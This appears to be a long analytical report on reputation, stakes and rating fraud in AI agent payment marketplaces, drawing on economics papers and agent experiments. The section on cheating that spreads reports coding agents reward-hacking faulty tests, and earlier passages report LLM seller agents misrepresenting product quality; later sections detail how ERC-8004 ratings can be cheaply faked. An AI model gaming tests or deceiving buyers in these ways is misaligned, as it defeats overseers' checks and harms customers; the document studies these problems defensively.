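| Karten and colleagues | Buyers' recent votes on each seller | Buyer agents | Ratings exposed bad sellers, but buyers did not use them consistently |
| Liu and colleagues | How fully each agent had paid, and been paid | The trading agents | Agents that paid more fully ended up richer |
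| Yang and colleagues | A score that fell with complaints | The simulation's demand formula | Low-rated sellers lost sales, but lied less only with the note |

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o sellers chose both the real quality of a product and the quality they advertised. Buyers learned the real quality after each purchase and left a positive or negative vote, which became visible some rounds later. Sellers still misled buyers when votes were the only check on them, but did so less when they could also lose a deposit for a false claim. Votes alone were therefore not enough to prevent deception, but the study doesn't show whether they reduced it, because every version of the market had them.

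Liu and colleagues report the most favourable result, but it is a correlation (0.44) between how fully an agent paid and how rich it became. They read it as evidence that the market pushes unfair payers aside. However, agents built on better models could both judge work better and earn more, which would produce the same pattern.

Karten and colleagues give the clearest evidence on how buyers use ratings. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and one dishonest party ran several of the seller accounts. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the dishonest accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 out of 1. When nine of the twelve seller accounts were dishonest, those nine took only 10% to 17% of the revenue, so buyers avoided most of the fraud. But buyers also bought less in total, and they still paid some sellers despite their poor ratings. With six dishonest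 accounts, telling buyers to check each listing against the seller's rating and the usual price cut the dishonest accounts' share by about 30%.

These results suggest that buyer agents are often the weak point. Ratings reliably affected sales when a formula applied them, as in the complaint study and the job market. When language models had to decide how much to penalize a seller for a bad record, they often gave too much weight to price. A seller that expects this has less reason to protect its record.

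### Cheating that spreads

Agents also learn from other agents that break rules without being punished. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. They could also cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

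Among agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. The share was 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when the record contained only honest work. Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even without an example to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

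Agents still copied cheats that had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that later saw a cheat in the record copied it. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

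Cheating was less persistent than these figures suggest. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, but all 3,055 agents across those networks followed the rule on the next problem.

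Most pay-per-call sellers are less exposed to this than Vaid's teams because they start each call afresh and don't see one another's answers. The risk is greater if an orchestrator shows new sellers work it has already accepted, or if a marketplace publishes accepted results as examples. Suppose a report agent accepts any summary with the right headings and length. If later sellers saw an accepted summary that didn't use the registry entries, they would learn that they could skip the entries and still have their work accepted.

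### From simulations to live markets

All of these experiments except Vaid's used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Erlei and Meub used a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1, and Lei and colleagues used the older GPT-4o. Newer models might be more careful buyers, but they might also be better at spotting when a seller can cheat safely. Models of similar age differ greatly, so it would be unwise to predict either change from a general improvement in ability.

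The money was simulated, and the prompts supplied many of the agents' motives. Erlei and Meub told their agents to act as participants in an experiment and find a strategy. Sellers with no stated objective cheated almost as much as those told to maximise their own payoff, so the selfish instruction doesn't explain the cheating, but the game setting might. There were also few repetitions. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times, and the uneven draw of problems in Erlei and Meub's study shows how much chance can affect the results. Sixteen rounds with a known end is also a very short history compared with that of a service that answers thousands of calls a day.

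The findings about buyers probably apply best to live markets, because a live buyer agent does choose between sellers by reading prices and descriptions. The findings about sellers are harder to apply, because the seller's owner usually decides which model to run and how long it may reason, and the language model that writes a summary may control neither.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) comes closer to that situation with an experiment on human owners. Participants played a one-off version of the same credence-goods game for real money. Human sellers could delegate their decisions to a language model and, in some versions, choose its objective. Most were willing to delegate, and the two most popular objectives by far were to maximise the combined payoff and to maximise the seller's own. When buyers, who were also human, could see which objective a seller had chosen,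 they favoured sellers who had chosen the combined payoff, and the market became much more efficient. The improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden. An x402 payment request has no field for a seller's instructions, and a buyer could not verify them even if it did.

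## When does a good reputation stop a seller from cheating?

A buyer that can't see a seller's instructions can still look at how the seller has treated earlier customers. That record keeps the seller honest only if losing it would cost more than cheating brings in. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this holds. They assumed that no court enforces the sale and that buyers tell one another whenever a seller cheats, so a seller that cheats once loses its future customers. Even then, a seller whose price only just covers its costs will cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. Buyers therefore have to keep paying a price above cost to get good quality.

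### How much profit is enough

Suppose an honest seller earns a profit *m* on each sale and could save a further *g* by cheating. A cheated customer exposes the seller with probability *d*, and after that nobody buys from it. The seller values each future sale a fraction *r* less than the one before, mainly because it may have closed by then. Its future profit is worth *m/r*, so honesty pays if

*d × m/r ≥ g*

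Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same condition as a minimum price for good quality. In the forty-cent example, an honest report agent earns $0.25 per report, and it would save another $0.15 by skipping the records and the summary. The table also shows what happens if a price war cuts the price to $0.16.

| Price of the report | Honest profit | Further sales the agent expects | Cheated customers who must expose it |
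|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $0.25 | About 100 | 0.6% |
| $0.40 | $0.25 | About 10 | 6% |
| $0.16 | $0.01 | About 100 | 15% |
| $0.16 | $0.01 | About 10 | More than all of them |

At forty cents, reputation strongly deters cheating even if very few customers notice bad work. It fails to deter cheating in the bottom row, where the agent has little profit to lose and not long to earn it. Live markets may often resemble the bottom row, since Bitquery found that few sellers on Base keep taking payments from one month to the next.

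Late discovery can also make cheating profitable. Shapiro's formula for delays implies that if every cheated customer found out, but only a hundred sales later, the agent would need a profit of about $0.256 per report to stay honest (with *r* at 1%). At the full price, it earns slightly less than that. Errors in a due-diligence report could easily take that long to show.

A minimum standard helps because it reduces what a seller can save by cheating. If the marketplace reliably removed report agents that skipped the five-cent registry lookup, the most an agent could save would fall from $0.15 to $0.10, and a third fewer customers would need to expose it. But Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, found that even the best minimum standard generally removes some products that some buyers want.

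In most markets, a seller can stay in business after being caught cheating once. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers on eBay and found that a seller's first negative rating changed weekly sales growth from 5% to -8%. Later negative ratings had much less effect. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left. Some may have cheated buyers because they planned to leave and no longer needed a good reputation, but sellers whose businesses were failing for other reasons would show the same pattern.

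### When a new name is free

Klein and Leffler state in a footnote that a seller caught cheating can't return to the industry under a new name. In an agent marketplace, a seller often can return this way, and in Coinbase's Bazaar it can do so for the price of one paid call. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation remains when new names are free.

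In their model, strangers meet in random pairs. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, and in each round newcomers replace a share *α* of the players. When names are permanent, punishing whoever cheated in the previous round is enough to make nearly everyone cooperate. When names are free, a player can cheat and return as a newcomer under a new name, so trusting newcomers rewards cheating.

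The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players cheat them at first, and they cooperate anyway in order to become established. Dropping a name then means paying again. This costs the community

*α / (2 − α)*

of what full cooperation would produce, or about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 14% if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. Established players have to be better off than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to established players. Starting newcomers on small jobs also creates a gap, but it wastes more because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

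In Shapiro's market, the dues are a low opening price. In the earlier example, a good call costs 4 cents to supply and a bad one costs 1 cent. A careful newcomer has to sell its first call for 1 cent, since any higher price would attract sellers planning to cheat once and leave. It loses 3 cents on that call and eventually earns them back through the higher price of later calls. An honest seller that closes early never recovers the loss, which it had to take only because buyers couldn't tell it from a returning cheat.

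### Rating, depth and temptation

So far, the seller's gain from cheating has stayed the same however good its name is. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, drop that assumption. They describe a seller's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The rating *F* is how well customers have judged it on average, and the depth *M* is how much recent evidence supports that rating. Together they determine *v*, the value of the trade that customers entrust to the seller. In the paper's simulations,

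*v = √(F × M)*

so a perfect rating with almost no history behind it attracts almost no trade, and neither does a long history of bad work.

In each period, the seller can be honest or cheat. An honest seller earns a fee *f* on each dollar of trade, pays for the work, and bears the cost of keeping a stake, a deposit that it loses if it cheats. If the stake is a share *s* of the trade and holding it costs a fraction *a* of its value, the honest payoff is

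*fv − asv − cost of the work*

A cheating seller takes a share *θ* of the trade, loses the stake and pays *k* to restart:

*θv − sv − k*

After that, it has to work with a damaged reputation or a new name.

The paper's main point is that the trade *v* appears in both formulas. A better reputation brings more future fees, which the seller would lose by cheating, but it also gives the seller access to more of other people's money. Gatta and colleagues show that the second effect can be larger, in which case the most trusted sellers have the most reason to cheat.

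### How large a stake removes the one-period gain

If the seller looks only at the current period and we leave out the cost of the work, cheating and honesty pay the same when

*θv − sv − k = fv − asv*

Solving for the stake gives

*s = (θ − f − k/v) / (1 − a)*

Suppose the fee is 5%, the seller can take 80% of the trade, the most trusted seller handles $100, restarting costs $2, and holding the stake costs 2% of its value. The stake has to be (0.80 − 0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 74.5% of the trade. With a stake of $74.49, a seller who cheats takes $80, loses the stake and pays $2 to restart, which leaves $3.51. An honest seller earns $5 and pays $1.49 to hold the stake, which also leaves $3.51.

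| Trade entrusted to the seller | Stake needed | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | None | $0 |
| $10 | 56.1% | $5.61 |
| $100 | 74.5% | $74.49 |
| $1,000 | 76.3% | $763.27 |

The restart cost is enough to deter a very small seller but hardly matters to a large one. The formula also sets the stake slightly too low, because a seller who cheats usually saves the cost of doing the work. If honest work on the $100 cost $1, the stake would have to rise to about 75.5%.

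### What future income changes

The one-period threshold ignores the future fees an honest seller would earn, so it can greatly overstate the stake needed to deter cheating. The full model compares the seller's lifetime income from staying honest with its lifetime income from cheating, including what it could earn after restarting.

The comparison is easiest when reputations change very slowly. An honest seller with $100 of trade and no stake earns $5 per period. If it values each period's income 5% less than the previous one's, all those fees together are worth $100, more than the $80 it could take. If it discounts by 10%, they are worth only $50. Doubling the trade to $200 doubles both sides, so the patient seller has even more reason to stay honest and the impatient one has even more reason to cheat. Without a stake, temptation rises with reputation if

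*θ > f / (1 − β)*

where *β* is the value today of a dollar received next period. With a 5% fee and a takeable share of 80%, the turning point is a discount of 6.25% per period.

Applying the paper's formulas for this slow-moving case to the earlier numbers, and assuming that a restarted seller handles $1 of trade per period, gives these stakes:

| Discount per period | Stake needed on $100 of trade |
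|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 35.5% |
| 20% | 59.1% |
| Future ignored | 74.5% |

A marketplace can't observe how patient a seller is, and a seller that plans to leave next week belongs in the bottom row whatever its record. The 74.5% stake is therefore a cautious choice for a marketplace that has no information about its sellers' plans.

Gatta and colleagues solve the model numerically for reputations that change faster. In general, larger stakes and more patient sellers reduce the range of reputations at which cheating is the best choice. So does forcing a cheat to start again under a new name instead of letting it keep the old one. An old name can be worth keeping even after a theft, despite Friedman and Resnick's warnings about new names. If each new rating has a weight of 1%, a theft rated zero lowers a perfect rating only to 0.99, and a seller with a long record loses about half a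 percent of its trade. An average rating is therefore a weak punishment for a single large theft, and the marketplace has to remove the seller as well.

Stakes also cost sellers money when nobody cheats. In the $100 example, holding the deposit uses up 30% of the seller's fees. That makes extra trade less valuable, so the seller has less reason to do good work to attract it. Gatta and colleagues prove that an honest seller's effort never rises with the stake, and they recommend the smallest stake that deters cheating. They also find that effort tends to fall as the rating rises, because a seller near the top has less to gain from improving further.

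The model assumes that cheating always damages the seller's record and that trade responds to the record by a fixed formula. Both assumptions make reputation look more effective at deterring cheating. In the experiments with AI buyers, some agents kept paying sellers with poor ratings, and a seller that expects such buyers would expect to lose less trade by cheating.

### What each kind of seller can take

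The takeable share differs greatly between services. The table compares the gain from cheating once with the honest profit on one job. It uses the prices from the forty-cent example and adds a one-cent data query that costs the seller half a cent to answer properly.

| Service and cheat | Honest profit per job | Extra gain from cheating once | Honest jobs needed to earn that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
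| Data query, answered with made-up data | $0.005 | $0.005 | 1 |
| Summary, written by a model at half the price | $0.08 | $0.01 | One eighth |
| Report, without the records or summary | $0.25 | $0.15 | 0.6 |
| Forwarding $20,000, with 1% diverted | $0.40 | $200 | 500 |
| Forwarding $20,000, with all of it kept | $0.40 | $20,000 | 50,000 |

If buyers quickly notice when a data seller skips work, losing one or two future sales costs the seller more than it saved. But buyers of summaries and reports often don't notice, and future profit, however large, doesn't deter a seller that expects never to be caught.

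A data seller can still gain more by cheating many buyers at once. Ten thousand made-up answers would save it $50, and software can supply them before the first bad rating appears. Klein and Leffler find that, at an interest rate of 5% per period, some price will keep sellers honest as long as a cheating seller can't add more than 20 times its normal output. An agent with spare computing capacity might be able to exceed that limit, which a seller of physical goods would struggle to do.

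Custody is different because the amount an agent could steal has little to do with its fee. No plausible reputation makes it worthwhile for an agent to forward $20,000 honestly for a fee of forty cents. With a 1% fee, the agent would earn $200 per transfer and could make $20,000 from 100 honest jobs. Similarly, Adam Smith wrote in 1776, in a passage that Klein and Leffler quote, that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

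Buyers can also limit how much any one seller can take. A rating sets no such limit, so an agent that pays whatever a highly rated seller asks could lose any amount. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a network in which each participant states how many dollars of trust it extends to others. A payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along a path from buyer to seller. A good or neutral review frees that trust for reuse, and a bad one uses it up permanently. If honest participants extend $20 in total to a group of cheats, they can never have more than $20 at risk with the group at once, however many accounts it creates. New sellers pay a fee for their first connection, another form of dues. Approving a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, which is far too much for a one-cent query but trivial for a $20,000 transfer.

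### Making a name costly to drop

In the one-period example, a restart cost could replace the stake only if it rose from $2 to $75. Entry fees are the simplest way to raise it. Suppose one cheated customer in a hundred exposes the report agent. The agent then saves an average of $15 by cheating before it needs a new name, so the fee has to be at least $15. An honest agent would need 60 sales to earn that back. Most of the payment addresses that Ling and colleagues found in the Bazaar took in less than $15 in total.

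Friedman and Resnick raise the same objection with an example in which rich participants care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. Any fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out.

Tying each agent to a verified owner avoids this problem, because the owner can't buy a second identity. The owner has to be verified rather than the agent, because an agent can easily be copied. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes it as an open problem to define a unique agent without relying on a single registrar. Verification would also increase what an owner loses by cheating if a marketplace banned all of the owner's agents together, or if a victim could sue the owner. The ban is the more credible threat for a purchase as small as a forty-cent report.

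Verified owners need not be publicly named. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an intermediary issue each person one certificate per marketplace, using a form of encryption that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. *Personhood credentials* (2024) sets out similar rules, under which each issuer gives a person only one credential and using it discloses almost nothing. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for China in which the police ministry's identity service knows the person behind a reference number, and a second body knows which agents belong to that number. The second body could therefore link a cheat's agents to one another without learning the cheat's name.

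None of these schemes stops an owner from paying someone else to register. The Chinese design is more vulnerable to this because it verifies a person only once, rather than for each new agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) would tie an agent to its operator's biometric data and prove which program is running, so an operator couldn't earn a reputation with one program and then secretly switch to another. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would instead have agents trade through registered legal entities, whose signatures a buyer could check against a public registry in an estimated 100 to 300 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a paid call, but an owner could abandon one company and register another unless registration is expensive or the registry records who owns each company.

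The privacy objection is strongest when one identity covers many markets, because everything the owner has bought or sold then follows them further, along with any bad record. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a seller of sex toys who also sells children's toys and would rather keep the two apart. If a government issues the credentials, it could also force services to hand over their records, a risk raised in *Personhood credentials*. Verification can also turn away honest people who lack the right documents or don't want the trouble. Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* questions the common belief that a simple account requirement does little harm to an online community. These drawbacks seem worth accepting for agents that hold customers' money, but they are hard to justify for sellers of one-cent data, who can take almost nothing.

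Portable records, which a seller can take from one marketplace to another, make a good name more valuable, so the seller has more to lose by cheating. But a portable record may also pass to a new owner. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a cheat could buy a good name and exploit it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes identities that nobody can transfer, with a single score that covers several blockchains. However, an owner who plans to retire has less reason to keep a name clean if nobody can buy it. A ban on transfers also can't stop an owner from privately selling the key that controls the identity.

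The argument that reputation deters cheating assumes that a good record takes time and honest work to build. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a single piece of feedback costing $0.0027 is enough to fabricate an agent's reputation on Base. A seller that can replace its record at that price loses almost nothing if cheating ruins it.

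## How are ratings faked, and what limits it?

Ratings deter cheating only if they reflect what buyers experienced. On human marketplaces they often don't, partly because sellers buy positive reviews and partly because honest buyers rate generously.

Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined 36,233 eBay sales from February 1999. Buyers rated the seller in just over half of them, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive. Sellers could rate buyers too. They gave a negative rating 19.4% of the time after receiving a negative or neutral one, compared with 1.2% overall, so some buyers may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation. (A parcel lost in the post would annoy both sides and produce the same pattern.)

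The few complaints still helped predict later ones. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated that a seller with 100 positive ratings and no complaints had a 0.18% chance of a poor rating on the next sale, and that three complaints raised the chance to 0.53%. eBay's headline score, which subtracted negative ratings from positive ones, was almost the same for both sellers.

Honest ratings also drift upwards. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average seller ratings had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to raters lowering their standards. Filippas and colleagues attribute this to raters' wish not to harm sellers. Once most ratings are excellent, a merely good one harms the seller, so raters stop giving it. Raters in that marketplace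 were candid when their feedback was private, but scores began to climb once it became public. A buyer agent could avoid the drift by rating against a fixed test, such as whether a registry entry matched the official record.

### Buying good reviews

Yelp's filter marks about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used those reviews as a stand-in for fraud and found that restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which gain less from Yelp, cheated less. Restaurants facing more competition received more fake negative reviews.

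*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit searched Amazon for the product, bought it at full price and, often after about ten days, posted a five-star review. The seller then refunded the recruit through PayPal. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase".

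After sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, their products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. Many sellers also cut prices or advertised at the same time, so to isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. They compared sellers who had recruited just before or during the deletion with sellers who had recruited at other times. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a summary of the work, puts the effect on a product's sales rank at about 16%.

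When the recruiting stopped, ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks and one-star reviews became more common. This suggests that most of the products were poor, rather than good products that needed help getting started. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. At that speed, many x402 sellers would have disappeared before anyone corrected their ratings.

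### Ratings on ERC-8004

An ERC-8004 rating doesn't require a purchase at all. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, from June 2026, covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch in early 2026 until May 13. By then, the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents. (According to Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the AgentValve payment network, registrations had passed 550,000 by October.)

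| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
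| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. About half of those on Ethereum and over a third on Base have no link to a registration file, and 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share one stock description of a trading agent. The second row of the table counts services that agents declare, so the share of agents that would answer a call may be lower than it shows. Agents with no link to a file still received ratings. They made up 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, and a buyer could not have learned from the registry how to call them.

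The scores are also hard to compare. Reviewers can record stars, percentages, response times or revenue in dollars, and the standard sets no scale. Even under the label "review", some reviewers used 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100.

The registry's own summary function takes a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *τ* with one rating of

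*(n + 1)τ − nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to 0, and the contract accepts values far larger than that.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack but not slower ones. An attacker would then need

*n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)*

perfect ratings to reach the target. Raising an agent from 80 to 90 when it has 20 ratings would take 20 more, at a cost of about 5 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the median one could reach 90 with a single perfect rating.

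The ERC-8004 specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to abuse and requires anyone requesting a summary to specify which reviewers to count. But a buyer agent that has never dealt with any of the reviewers has no basis for choosing among them, and the services that were supposed to rate reviewers had not emerged by May.

### How the flagging works, and how it could err

The study flags Sybil identities, which are many accounts secretly controlled by one party. A new wallet can't pay a blockchain's fees until someone sends it some of that blockchain's currency, so the researchers traced each reviewer's first funding back to its origin. They treated reviewers with a common origin as one candidate group, even across blockchains.

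Some groups of reviewers behaved much as if a single operator controlled them. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100 in an unbroken run of transactions, and 79 of those wallets did nothing afterwards. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that blockchain's total.

Sharing a funder is weaker evidence than this behaviour. Customers of the same crypto exchange can share a funder without knowing each other, because the exchange's wallet sends each of them their first money. The study excludes smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders but describes no filter for exchanges. A company that pays new users' first fees would create the same false link.

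One party may also control many reviewers without inflating anyone's score. In the large group on BNB Smart Chain, 73% of the ratings were 70 out of 100, an unlikely score for fake praise. Among agents on that blockchain with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically lowered the score by about 9 points. On Base they made almost no difference. Some of this activity could come from automated rating services or from people producing ratings in bulk for another reason. The pattern on Ethereum is more consistent with self-promotion, since flagged ratings there typically raised scores by 11 points, and by 16 points for agents that declared a service.

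The method can also miss coordinated reviewers if their operator funds each wallet through a different exchange, or through a smart contract, as the operator of the 80 wallets on Base did. The researchers had to trace that group separately.

Few ratings come with evidence of a purchase. This finding doesn't depend on the flagging and is harder to dispute. The researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had paid for something without mentioning it. Only 6.2% had ever sent anyone a USDC payment of the kind x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

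*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends some simple repairs: a fixed scale for each kind of rating, a median instead of an average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times). With a median, a single extreme value has little effect, and an attacker needs about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones. That is still cheap on Base, where the average rated agent has only 4.3 ratings and the five fakes needed to outnumber them would cost 1.4 cents.

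### Proof of payment

One remedy is to accept ratings only from paying customers. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 770 ratings had this field filled in, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

Even a real payment can be hard to connect to the agent being rated. Of the 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment by its unique number, 668 pointed to payments into one escrow account that holds money for many sellers, so the payment record alone doesn't show which seller the buyer hired.

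Even if the registry could verify every payment, a seller could pay itself from another wallet, as in wash trading, and get the money back. The table adds Coinbase's charge of $0.001 per payment to the fee for a rating on Base. The last row applies the cost formula that He and colleagues derived for Amazon sellers.

| Fake rating | Cost |
|---|---|
| ERC-8004 on Base, no payment required | $0.0027 |
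| Payment required, seller praises itself | $0.0037 |
| Payment required, seller attacks a rival's forty-cent report | $0.4037 |
| Five-star Amazon review of a $25 product that costs $15 to make | About $19 |

On Amazon, a fake review costs the seller a product, Amazon's 8% commission, the sales tax and PayPal's fee. The seller in the last row earns $8 from each genuine sale, so the review has to bring in at least 2.4 more genuine sales to break even. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would earn only $3 per sale and need 8.1 more. Faking is therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price, which will often be the low-quality ones.

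A report agent uses up nothing when it fakes a sale, so the $0.25 it earns from one extra customer would pay for 67 fake ratings, each with a valid proof of payment.

Proof of payment works much better against malicious bad ratings. A rival that wants to attack the report agent has to pay it forty cents each time. Similarly, He and colleagues expect few fake negative reviews in the market they studied because an attacker would have to buy the competitor's product at full price.

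### Separate records for different work

A seller can also mislead buyers with an honestly earned record, by building it on easy work and then using it to win harder work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each kind of task, which would also show how strictly the results were checked.

In one example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate and 10 security tasks, all checked by automatic tools. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single score would probably favour the first agent. With separate records for each type of task, the client would ignore the debugging work and choose the second agent, because it has done more audits and experts have checked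 them.

In the forty-cent example, dividing the records would stop a report agent from using thousands of correct registry lookups as evidence that it can judge a company. It would not stop the agent from faking ratings for reports, and the proposal has not been tested. Each record would also contain fewer ratings, making it easier to distort. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that agents could collude with the parties that check their work, and they suggest assigning checkers at random.

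### Weighting raters by trust

Another approach is to give more weight to ratings from trusted raters. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust in 2003 to do this in file-sharing networks. Each participant divides one unit of trust among those that have served it well. The score of participant *j* is

*tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + …) + apⱼ*

where *c₁ⱼ* is the share of its trust that participant 1 gives to *j*, and *t₁* is participant 1's own score. Since every score depends on the others, the algorithm repeats the calculation until they settle. The last term reserves a fraction *a* of all trust for a few participants chosen in advance as trustworthy, and *pⱼ* is *j*'s share of it, which is zero for everyone else.

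Suppose that a group of fake accounts praise only one another, while everyone else gives the group a share *e* of their trust. If all the scores add up to 1, the group's total, *T*, satisfies

*T = (1 − a)[T + e(1 − T)]*

which gives

*T = (1 − a)e / [a + (1 − a)e]*

If *a* is 20% and *e* is 1%, the group ends up with 3.8% of all trust. It would have only 0.8% if its members gave their own trust to outsiders, so praising one another still helps. But the number of accounts isn't in the formula, so adding a thousand more would not raise the total. Without the participants chosen in advance, *a* would be zero and the group would end up with all the trust, because trust would flow in and never leave.

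To resist Sybil identities, which are fake accounts controlled by one participant, a nontrivial scoring rule must start by treating some participants differently from others. A rule is symmetric if it considers only the pattern of ratings, not who gave them. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric rule can resist Sybil identities, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

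An attacker could copy the entire network with its own accounts, creating a fake counterpart for every participant and every rating. A symmetric rule scores accounts only by the pattern of ratings, so the counterpart of the most trusted seller would get the same score as the real one. At the median fee, copying all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the agents.

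Asymmetric rules avoid this by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer or a participant chosen in advance. A path of trust leads from there to the copy only if a real participant trusts one of the fakes. EigenTrust is asymmetric when it uses participants chosen in advance, but it ranks participants without limiting how much a buyer can lose to a highly ranked cheat.

### Capping what fake accounts can take

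AgentValve, an October 2026 proposal from Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money fake agents can put at risk by measuring trust in dollars. Suppose two honest agents each trust a cheat with up to $10. The cheat creates 10,000 fake agents and gives each one links worth $1,000. A payment from an honest buyer to any of them still has to cross one of the two $10 links, so the total at risk is at most $20.

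A program on the blockchain enforces the limit by reserving trust on every link that a payment crosses, so two payments can't rely on the same dollar of trust. A good review releases that trust and creates a new direct link from buyer to seller, worth as much as the payment. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk never exceeded the limit. Under two simpler rules, one that added up everyone's good ratings and one that added up reported sales, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake identities.

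The system also needs a set of founding agents to extend the first trust, and its designers assume these agents are honest. If a founder were dishonest, the guarantee would not cover the trust it extended. Whoever selects the founders therefore has much of the power of a marketplace operator that vets its sellers.

A new seller can buy its first trust from a founder for a non-refundable fee of $1 per dollar of trust. With $4 of trust, the report agent could have ten 40-cent reports awaiting review at once, and would have to sell 16 reports to earn back the fee. A cheat that paid $4 for trust and then took $4 from buyers who complained would gain nothing, however many names it used.

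The running costs are also high for small purchases. Approving a payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 if the agents already have a direct link, and submitting a good review adds $0.015 to $0.075. At the upper end, the two together exceed the report agent's $0.25 profit. Longer paths cost more, so the system suits repeat customers best.

A young network may also block many honest purchases. Zhang and colleagues built one with 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. The system approved at most 50, and for 44 of the payments no combination of paths had enough trust. In a simulated network with 8,192 participants and many more links, the system approved nearly all payments when it could split each one over two or more paths of up to ten links.

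Dishonest buyers can also permanently destroy trust between honest agents by giving good work bad reviews. The design limits this by requiring an attacker to pay honest sellers before it can send payments through them. If no path has more than six links, the attacker can destroy at most $5 of trust for each dollar it pays them.

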